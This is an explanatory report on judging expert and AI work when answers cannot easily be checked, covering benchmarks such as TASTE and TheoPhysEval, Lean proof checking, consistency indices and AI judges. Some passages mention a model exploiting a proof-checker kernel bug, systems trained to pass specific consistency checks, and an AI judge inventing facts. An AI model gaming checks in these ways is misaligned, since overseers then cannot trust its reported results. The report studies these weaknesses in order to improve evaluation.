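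Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researcher in 60% of the pairs. They estimate that another human expert would agree with the researcher in 77%. Often no second researcher had scored both proposals, so they based this estimate on scores from different people. In the 50 pairs where one second researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

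These are unusually clear cases. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, slightly more often than if one of them had tossed a coin. Baig and colleagues looked for the reasons in recordings of the discussions. In 17% of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix mistakes like these, but 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility.

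With so few pairs, luck matters for the models too. If 19 models had all guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% about half the time. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to reason for longer, which suggests that it was not just guessing. It improved by a similar amount when it had to score proposals one at a time.

Newer models have not closed the gap. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test and found two of them near chance and a third below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). A score below 50% can be bad luck, or it can mean that a model consistently prefers what experts dislike. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it agreed with them on only about four of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. On those 18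 pairs, models tended to choose the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were told not to concentrate on that. Hiding the question raised the models' scores on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

### When the experts are the answer key

Baig and colleagues want to measure whether a model could stand in for experts' advice. A model that matched experts' choices on TASTE could do so, but the quality of its choices would depend on the experts.

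If one proposal in each pair really is better, and experts make their mistakes independently, then two experts who agree 77% of the time must each be right about 87% of the time. A model that was always right would then match an expert's choices in 87% of pairs, and a model that matched them in 60% would be right in about 64%. Under these assumptions, a match rate above 77% would be evidence that a model had better judgment than a typical expert, so agreement with experts can still be a useful measure after models overtake people.

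This measure becomes much less useful if experts share their mistakes. The 95% target in Utah's acne pilot has the same problem. If a fashionable but wrong theory led the whole field to prefer the worse proposal in 30% of pairs, a model that was always right would score only 70%. A low score can therefore come from a model that judges poorly or from one that judges better than the experts.

Some evidence in TASTE suggests that the models really were poor judges. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points, which is a fault whichever proposal is better.

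Models do better on tests that use other standards. *TasteVal* (2026) scores judgments about experiments by how the experiments turn out, and the best model outscores human experts. The two tests cover different work, so they don't contradict each other. A model may be good at predicting which experiment will succeed but bad at judging which one is worth doing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

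*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals, which six AI models based on the literature up to 2025, with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chances of success. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which *IdeaTaste* takes as a sign that these were weak directions and not missed opportunities. That is probably right for most of them, but the ratings alone can't show how many good ideas the experts failed to appreciate. To find out, someone would have to carry out the research in a random sample of the proposals, including some that the experts were sure would fail.

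## Is checking work easier than doing it?

The number 8,633 is the product of two prime numbers. You can find them by hand by dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2. The 24th division, by 89, is the first that leaves no remainder. To check the answer, you only have to multiply 89 by 97.

The gap between checking a factorization and finding one widens quickly as numbers grow. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can multiply them in a split second, but recovering them from the product is practically impossible. If a mathematician discovered a way to do it, a child with a laptop could confirm her answers without looking at her credentials or track record. But the child still wouldn't learn how much larger a number she could factor.

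The views described so far differ on how much other work resembles factoring. Journals rely on referees to check research that the referees could not have done themselves, while Socrates thought that checking a doctor's work takes a doctor's knowledge.

Computer scientists say that a yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is short evidence for it that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. For the question "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 100?", the evidence is the number 89. Sudoku is similar. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the puzzles take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given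 any evidence. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that finding an answer is sometimes much harder than checking it.

NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so it doesn't show that checking is easy in general. If a driver says her delivery route is under 500 km, you can add up the distances, but nobody knows of a short piece of evidence that would always confirm a route is the shortest possible. Chess has the same difficulty. Suppose Black has 30 legal replies at every turn, and a grandmaster supplies White's answer to each. Checking a forced mate in two moves means following 30 lines of play, a mate in five means following 810,000, and a mate in 20 means following about 10^28.

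### The proof that twelve referees could not certify

In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74%. The proof combined some 300 pages of argument with large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computer calculations.

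Length alone makes a proof hard to certify, because one bad step can invalidate it. Suppose each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error that the referees missed. A proof with 1,000 steps would have a 90% chance of being free of such errors, and one with 10,000 steps would have only a 37% chance.

The journal published the proof anyway. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) explains that review continued after the full proof appeared in 2006, and lists errors in it, none of which overturned the result.

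In January 2003 Hales had announced a project to remove the remaining doubt through formal proof checking, in which a program verifies every step. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) presents the completed proof, which an international team wrote for two proof checkers, HOL Light and Isabelle. The team finished in 2014, after 11 years and with more than 20 contributors. Checking the proof this thoroughly may well have taken more work than finding it. But anyone with enough computing power can now repeat the check, so readers no longer have to rely on the referees.

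### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematicians now mostly use Lean, a proof checker that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began developing in 2013.

1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean's formal language.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof in the same language.
3. Lean expands the proof into very small steps.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

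The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whether it came from an expert, a beginner or a machine making random attempts. De Moura stresses that the trusted kernel is small and that other programs can check the proofs independently. This matters because a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and an AI system trained to pass the check might find and exploit the bug. Lean's developers published an account of one such bug in August 2026.

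A team led by Johan Commelin used the proof-checking software Lean to verify a proof they did not fully understand, according to Lean (2026), a presentation on the software's uses. Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had lingering doubts about the proof, which was his own, and asked for a formal check. The team simplified the proof and made only minor corrections.

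The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

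That slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a typing error required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

Long definitions make such mistakes harder to spot. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to know what Axiom's system proved, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

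People also have to check that the Lean code covers the result they care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an internal model, and about 45% of them came with some Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and it warned that some results without Lean code "could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

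A tool called Comparator makes part of this job easier. According to Lean's package directory, the user supplies one file with a trusted statement and another with the submitted proof, and lists the axioms the proof may use. The tool then checks that the submission proves the statement using only those axioms. A person still has to read the trusted statement, but not the proof.

### Accepting the results of autumn 2026

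On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* adds that writing and checking a formal version in Lean took another 17 hours. The formal check of Kepler's conjecture took 11 years, so AI has made this kind of checking much faster as well as making proofs easier to find.

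Judging the importance of the result still takes knowledge of the field. Proving any one of four statements would settle the official prize problem, and OpenAI proved the two in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Many mathematicians also wanted to know whether a fluid could break down without an outside force. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that it can, which Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. Lean can check both proofs, but it can't determine which is the greater advance.

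Checking the work also cannot establish who deserves credit for it. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa first developed the approach the AI used. Buckmaster and Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had been using a similar approach before OpenAI's announcement, and Buckmaster said he did not know whether their data had played a part. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI denied accessing any specific user's data to solve the problem. It had also written that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but it later issued a stronger denial. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI is the paper's named author, although the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked on it together. Settling such questions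 would require records of who knew what and when.

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P and NP differ. Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both come with versions written for Lean, a proof checker. The theorem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large grid quickly, but the theorem shows that no method using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can find the permanent. Specialists had known since the late 1970s what they wanted to prove, so they could check the statement even though they couldn't find the proof. Fortnow called it the year's most important result in computational complexity so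 far, a judgment no proof checker could make.

Some of the new proofs are far too long for anyone to read. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) puts the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by a mathematician working with Claude, at about 17 million lines. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. Even checking a proof by computer can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He would not vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

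The best-documented case of experts accepting such a proof comes from physics. In October OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The written version is 1,147 pages long, according to Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026). Five outside experts, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, reviewed the result. On 3 November Douglas, Gross and colleagues explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were checking whether the definitions and the statement in the Lean version matched the standard ones.

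The committee found two problems. Douglas and colleagues wrote in their statement of 25 November that OpenAI's formal theorem had at first been slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Someone who relied on Lean alone would have accepted a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced and missed the credit problem.

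The committee kept the proof private during its review, and mathematicians pressed for its release. The five experts still think a short delay is useful, but they have paused the practice of withholding material until physicists agree on a policy. Not everyone thinks the result changes much, and Huxiu reports that physicists regard the proof as confirming what they had already assumed.

### When the performer corrects the answer key

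Most physics has no equivalent of Lean, so examiners compare a final answer with an expert's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from physicists. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day, and specialists in neighbouring fields would take much longer. Where possible, the team asked for numerical answers that were hard to guess.

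The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to solve nearly 90% of the problems. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the organisers then showed Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Its response attributed the mistakes to the humans. The experts checked and agreed, which raised its score to 49 out of 50. None of the five systems solved the remaining problem, which involved a play on its wording.

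Astra had lost marks for the experts' mistakes, which could also happen in Utah's acne pilot. It regained the marks only because someone looked into the disagreements. The experts had missed the errors while solving the problems, but could recognise them once Astra pointed them out. This is good evidence that checking a specific objection can be easier than producing a correct solution. Any mistake that an expert and Astra shared would still be in the answer key.

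Other physics tests had similar trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 32% on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, and 47% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes an audit in which Yale physicists regraded the leading benchmarks. They concluded that the evaluations were broken and that the best models were already close to full marks.

Checking a whole argument takes more work than checking one objection. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reports that experts often had to work through a long solution in detail themselves to spot its logical errors. In such cases, checking a solution takes about as much work as producing one.

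### Buying what you cannot evaluate

John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems do what people want, thinks people greatly overestimate how much they can check. One of his examples is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, an English farmer protected his family from the disease by infecting them with cowpox. The king could have paid any price for the farmer's knowledge, but he had no way to tell it apart from the useless remedies.

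In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that problems in NP have misled people into thinking that checking is generally easier than doing. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, for instance, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can check, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied that the intuition comes from everyday life, not computer science. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and people can tell that software is useful without being able to program. Investigators often expose a fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it.

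On the example about programs, his side can also reply that a buyer who wants a program that stops doesn't have to judge every possible program. If she can't understand the one she's offered, she can reject it and ask for a simpler one. Scientific journals do the same when they ask an author to explain a step more clearly.

Asking again helps only if the buyer's check rarely passes bad work. Suppose one submission in 100 is sound, and she accepts every sound one but also 5% of the unsound ones. Out of 10,000 submissions, she would accept 100 sound ones and 495 unsound ones. A seller who learns what she looks for can increase the share of accepted work that is unsound.

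The two sides can disagree about the same software because they check it for different things. Wei points out that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Wentworth's side would ask whether it has security holes. A buyer could in principle demand a formal proof that it has none, but specifying exactly what the code should and should not do can take as much effort as writing it.

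Part of the dispute comes from confusing the claim that checking is easier than doing with the claim that checking is easy. A refrigerator may have defects that its owner never notices, so checking it isn't easy, but noticing them would probably still be easier than building a better refrigerator. Christiano's examples therefore support the claim that checking is usually easier than doing, while Wentworth's show that a buyer can still fail at it. Knowing that checking is the easier task is little help to someone who has to decide whether to accept a surgeon's advice or an AI system's code.

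In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike suggests a way to narrow the gap. He accepts that people are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large program, but argues that if a second AI model points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it. The physicists came to correct their answers to the TheoPhysEval problems this way. The method helps only with errors that the second model reports, and two advisers who argue opposite sides can still mislead a judge.

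### Looking for errors without a proof checker

In one test of how well people check work that has no formal standard, journal referees found under a third of the major errors planted in papers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader test, using correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammatical rules. Experts had identified the errors. A checker first had to say whether a solution was flawed, and then what was wrong with it.

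The table shows how often human experts and the best AI model correctly described an error in flawed work.

| Work checked | Human experts | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to medical exam questions | 34% | 80% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 60% | 77% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for a wrong reason | 26% | 40% |
| Sentences in answers about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
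| Sentences in answers about surgery | 85% | 82% |

The first row covers a single clinician, who also struggled to tell sound answers from flawed ones. On a scale that combines the share of sound answers a checker accepts with the share of accepted answers that are sound, the clinician scored 0.55 and the best model 0.94, while accepting every answer would have scored 0.44. The surgery figure comes from a majority vote of three clinicians who judged one sentence at a time, and their easier task explains part of the gap between the two medical rows.

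These results favour Wentworth's view that checking is often hard, even for a trained person reading work in their own field. They don't show that checking is harder than doing the work, because Recchia and colleagues did not compare the clinician's checking with how well the same clinician would have answered the questions. The researchers also used an AI model to decide whether each description of an error matched the experts', so some descriptions may have lost marks for their wording.

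A checker can recognize that a solution is wrong without knowing what is wrong with it. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at spotting flawed solutions but worse at identifying the error. A checker who rejects bad work for a mistaken reason will still be credited with a correct judgment, but may accept the same error when it appears in another form.

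The third row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who grades by final answers. When a bad argument reaches a correct conclusion, the checker has no wrong answer to start from, and both people and models missed most of the flaws. The human experts also agreed poorly with one another on these cases, so some of the flaws may have been debatable. A solution whose mistakes happened to cancel out would get full credit on a test such as TheoPhysEval, where only the final number is graded.

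The models in *FindTheFlaws* date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can find errors that experts have overlooked for years. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas, wrote one of the faulty TheoPhysEval solutions. He told Kagan-Kans that he now gives Astra one of his old papers each day, and that it comments on nearly every one. Karch still has to decide whether each comment is right.

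## What can consistency show when nobody has the answers?

Karch can judge Astra's comments because he wrote the papers. Often nobody can say whether an answer is right, but an evaluator can still ask the question twice. If a doctor reads the same notes on two days and rates a patient's risk of heart failure as high on one day and low on the other, at least one rating was wrong. Hodgson tested wine judges in the same way, with three glasses from one bottle.

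Consistency by itself is easy to achieve. A judge who gives every wine a bronze medal never contradicts himself, but his medals don't show which wines are better. A prominent theory of expertise, which Lee et al. (2012) summarise, therefore requires experts to respond differently to different cases and to do so consistently. Researchers have applied the theory to livestock judging, auditing, hiring and decisions in the oil and gas industry.

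### Rating each case twice

The theory comes with a score, the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index, which takes its name from the statistician William Cochran and the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency.

Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, calculate both parts from repeated ratings. If a judge rates n cases k times each, then

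discrimination = k × sum of (case average − overall average)² / (n − 1)

inconsistency = sum of (rating − case average)² / (n × (k − 1)).

Suppose two doctors each rate three patients' risk of heart failure from 0 to 100, and rate them again a month later.

| Patient | Doctor A's two ratings | Doctor B's two ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15, 25 | 48, 50 |
| 2 | 45, 55 | 49, 51 |
| 3 | 75, 85 | 50, 52 |

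Doctor A's averages are 20, 50 and 80, so her discrimination is 2 × (30² + 0² + 30²) / 2, or 1,800. Each of her six ratings is 5 points from its patient's average, so her inconsistency is 6 × 5² / 3, or 50. Her index is 36. Doctor B's discrimination and inconsistency are both 2, so his index is 1, about what someone writing down random numbers would score over many cases. His repeat ratings differed by only 2 points, compared with 10 for hers, but he hardly distinguished between the patients.

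A low CWS counts against a judge whatever the right answers are. If a judge rates each case twice and the differences between the two ratings are random, the correlation between the ratings and the truth cannot exceed √r, where r is the correlation between the first and second ratings. Here r is roughly (CWS − 1) / (CWS + 1), so the maximum correlation with the truth is about 0.97 for doctor A and zero for doctor B.

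A high score doesn't guarantee any minimum level of expertise, however. Suppose doctor A has misunderstood the disease and gives her highest ratings to the healthiest patients. Her index would still be 36 if she subtracted every rating from 100, which would put the patients in the right order. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars but whose predictions are unrelated to what happens. Weiss and Shanteau accepted this objection from the start. Good judges will have a high index, but so will anyone who responds consistently to an irrelevant feature, such as a doctor who rates patients' hearts by how tall the patients are.

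### Arithmetic, golf and air traffic

Weiss and colleagues tested the index on two tasks with known right answers. In the first, 20 students added and multiplied numbers in their heads. Each problem disappeared after three or five seconds, and every student saw every problem twice. In the second, 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine places. The golfers' index used only how far the ball rolled from each starting point, not the direction of the putt or the distance to the target.

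The index ranked people in roughly the right order. Its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.46 for the students and 0.68 for the golfers. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, it ordered about two out of three pairs of students and three out of four pairs of golfers correctly. These figures are imprecise because there were so few people, and the true correlation for golfers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9.

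When Weiss and colleagues used a simpler method, replacing the right answer with the group's average answer, the rank correlations with accuracy rose to 0.70 and 0.89. They recommend this method for tasks that people do reasonably well.

Both tasks also suited the index because everyone knew the target and would not keep aiming at the wrong one. A field where experts might share a false theory would be a much harder test.

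The scores also cannot be compared across tasks. One of the best students scored 3 on two-digit multiplication but 16 on three-digit multiplication, which is harder. The index can only compare people who have judged the same cases.

The consistency index may be most useful when performers are too good for an error count to separate them. Weiss and Shanteau (2007) studied teams running simulated air traffic control, and based the index on how long planes took to cross a sector of airspace. The index was more sensitive to improvement with practice than the number of operational errors was, because experts make so few errors. In realistic simulations with working controllers, those with higher scores also made fewer errors in keeping planes apart. But choosing crossing time as the measure took knowledge of the job, and an outsider might have chosen something irrelevant.

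### Pilots and geography students

The index was worse at detecting expertise in judging weather risks to flights. In *Measuring expertise in weather related aeronautical risk perception* (2009), Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in a series of flight scenarios. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience made no difference. The qualified pilots discriminated most between scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent, which cancelled the pilots' advantage.

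The students may have remembered their earlier ratings. Someone who remembers writing 60 can write 60 again without knowing anything about clouds. The researchers therefore added a distracting task to make remembering harder and ran a second study with only qualified pilots. This time, scores were related to flight experience.

Pauley (2007), in *Personal risk management in pilots*, developed the improved version further and compared pilots' scores with what they did in a flight simulator. Of 32 pilots who flew towards bad weather, 18 diverted, 12 carried on past the point where they had to decide, and two crashed. Their scores on the index were unrelated to these decisions. However, the pilots who diverted had rated the scenarios as riskier than the two who crashed had. The index discards this information, because adding 20 points to all of a pilot's ratings leaves their score unchanged.

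Memory is a bigger problem with computers. A chess engine that always searches the same way gives a repeated position exactly the same value, so its inconsistency is zero and its index is infinite. An evaluator has to ask the same question in a different form to learn anything from its consistency.

### Mirrored chessboards and opposite forecasts

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for questions whose right answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

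Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman open-source chess engine, using four rules that an amateur can verify. The engine scores positions from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win.

1. If White and Black swap positions and the turn passes to the other side, the value for the player to move should stay the same.
2. Rotating or reflecting the board should not change the value, provided there are no pawns and nobody can castle.
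3. If a player has only one legal move, the position should have the same value before and after it.
4. Playing the engine's own recommended move should leave the value almost unchanged.

The table shows how often two values that should have matched were more than a given distance apart.

| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 apart | Over 0.25 apart | Over 0.5 apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
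| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Only one legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

Large failures were rare, but they still occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero because the move let White force checkmate. An amateur could have found this superhuman player's blunder by comparing the two estimates, without understanding the position.

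When the engine searched eight times as many positions, the failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also tried a program that kept altering positions to make the mismatch larger. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. As with KataGo, looking for weaknesses revealed far more of them than ordinary use would.

In the forecasting test, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 answered questions about events that had not yet happened. The chance of an event and the chance that it does not happen should add up to one, and rewording a question should not change the answer. If a quantity can only move in one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Everest, forecasts for later dates should not move the other way. Forecasts should also obey Bayes' rule, so P(A | B) × P(B) should equal P(B | A) × P(A). The table shows how often each model broke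 a rule badly.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that move one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worse than it should. For the first two checks, a failure counted as bad if the probabilities were off by more than 0.2. For Bayes' rule, Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the gap before applying the same limit, so any gap above 0.04 counted as bad.

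The models' answers varied even when the researchers asked the same question four times in identical words, but this randomness accounted for less than 20% of the bad failures on reworded questions.

Tests on legal decisions gave mixed results. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decided again after researchers had made each suspect's record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail with the original record but granted it with a worse one. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

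These language models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the problem has not disappeared. In 2026, swapping the order of two proposals still changed models' answers on TASTE.

### Why passing proves so little

An inconsistency shows that there is an error and sets a minimum for its size. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and its negation 55%, the two add up to 115% instead of 100%, so at least one is off by 7.5 points or more, though the check doesn't show which.

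Consistent answers are not guaranteed to be right. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes the checks on negation, rewording and Bayes' rule. A chess program that values every position at zero passes all four chess checks. The CWS index would detect both, because neither distinguishes between cases. But it would not detect a forecaster whose probabilities are wrong but vary sensibly and fit together.

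Developers can also train a system to pass the particular checks that evaluators use. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. Its failure rate on negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but it did no better on the other checks they repeated, and its failure rates rose slightly on reworded questions (to 17.3%) and Bayes' rule (to 68.6%). An evaluator who saw only the negation results would have concluded that the model had become a much more coherent forecaster.

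An inconsistency proves an error only if the question has one right answer. Air traffic controllers rejected almost a quarter of their own earlier solutions when they believed a computer had suggested them. If there are two safe ways to keep a pair of planes apart, a controller can prefer one on Monday and the other on Friday without making an error.

Consistency checks are therefore useful mainly for rejecting individual answers, and are less reliable for ranking systems by ability. GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on all four forecasting checks, and Leela became more consistent as it searched more. But Fluri and colleagues found that among chess engines of different designs, the more consistent ones are not necessarily stronger players.

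### Better than the people who wrote the labels

Consistency checks can show that a system is sometimes wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) examines whether imperfect human answers can show that a system is better than the people who gave them. The method applies to classifiers, which sort items into categories, and needs several people to label the same items.

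1. Suppose the labellers are right a share p of the time. If one labeller being right makes it no less likely that another is, two of them will both be right at least p² of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so p² cannot exceed their rate of agreement, and p cannot exceed its square root.
2. Compare the classifier with the labellers' majority verdict. Where the majority is right, agreeing with it means being right. Where the majority is wrong, assume that the classifier is more likely to choose the right label than any particular wrong one. Its accuracy is then at least as high as its rate of agreement with the majority.
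3. If the classifier's minimum is higher than the labellers' maximum, the classifier is more accurate than the average labeller.

For example, if labellers agree on 81% of items, their average accuracy is at most 90%. A classifier that matches the majority label on 92% of items must be at least 92% accurate, so it is more accurate than the average labeller, even though nobody knows which labels are right.

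Xu and colleagues tested the method on pictures containing 20 to 40 coloured shapes. Ten online workers said which colour or shape was most common, and a computer supplied the correct answers. The workers were right about 84% of the time on colours and 54% on shapes. Both assumptions held, and the limits were correct. But the method could detect that the stronger of two classifiers was better than the workers only with more than four workers on colours and more than six on shapes.

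Xu and colleagues then tested real tasks with no certain answers. In one, labellers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The labellers' accuracy was at most 90.4%, while a 2020 model called SemBERT matched the majority on 91.9% of 10,000 items. For sentiment in text, with only positive and negative as options, the labellers' limit was 96.0% and the best model reached 97.1%. After allowing for chance and using a slightly tighter, approximate limit for the labellers, the researchers were 99.99% confident that the model was more accurate than the labellers on the first task, but only 62% confident on the second, which had 1,821 items.

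The method was inconclusive for sentiment with five grades. The best model matched the labels on 59% of items, below even the tighter limit of 66% for the labellers. The model might still have been more accurate than the labellers, because even a perfect classifier matches the majority only as often as the majority is right. The method can therefore miss a superhuman system, and it cannot measure how far such a system surpasses humans.

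The assumption about the classifier is the weak point, because developers often train classifiers on labels from similar people. Suppose that on 90% of items each labeller is right 95% of the time and the classifier 97%. The other 10% are sarcastic reviews, which 70% of labellers misread and the classifier, having learned from such labels, always misreads. With a large panel, the calculation gives this result:

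| | Limit from the method | True accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average labeller | at most 93.4% | 88.5% |
| Classifier | at least 97.3% | 87.3% |

The method certifies the classifier as better than people when the classifier is actually slightly worse, again because of correlated errors. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions against a small number of answers known to be correct. Here, even 50 sarcastic reviews whose writers had explained what they meant would expose the problem.

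### Choosing an AI judge before the experts arrive

Developers who use one AI model to grade another often have no expert grades to test the grader against. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to narrow down the possible judges before using experts' time. They tried it on a system that coaches dental hygiene students. Five AI judges scored the system's answers on seven measures. Two of the judges were commercial models, and the other three could run on a college's own computers.

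The procedure first checks for missing, duplicated or constant scores. It then tests whether each local judge agrees with the commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agree with each other, and whether any judge favours models from its own family. It also checks whether the choice of coach depends on the choice of judge.

Two local judges passed the agreement test on six of the seven measures. No judge met the researchers' criterion for favouring its own family. The procedure also exposed faults that the raw scores had hidden. Some of one coach's answers had been cut off, and one commercial judge reported invented facts that no other judge found.

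None of this shows that the judges were accurate, as DeShong and colleagues acknowledge. The judges may share a bias, as the AI judges in *LitReview Arena* seemed to. The agreement test also treats the commercial judges as the standard, so it could drop a local judge that disagrees with them because it is better. A judge passes if the data show no clear difference, so having less data makes it easier to pass.

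The comparison of coaches shows how little agreement among judges can settle. The coach built on the model Granite had the higher average in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and measure. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five judges read the same answers, including the rival's unfinished ones. Under their own rule, DeShong and colleagues could not distinguish the two coaches on any measure.

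Their last step is for dental hygiene experts to grade the answers without seeing the judges' scores. A judge would pass if it agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. The experts have not yet graded the answers.

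## Can a weaker judge cope with experts who argue or mislead?

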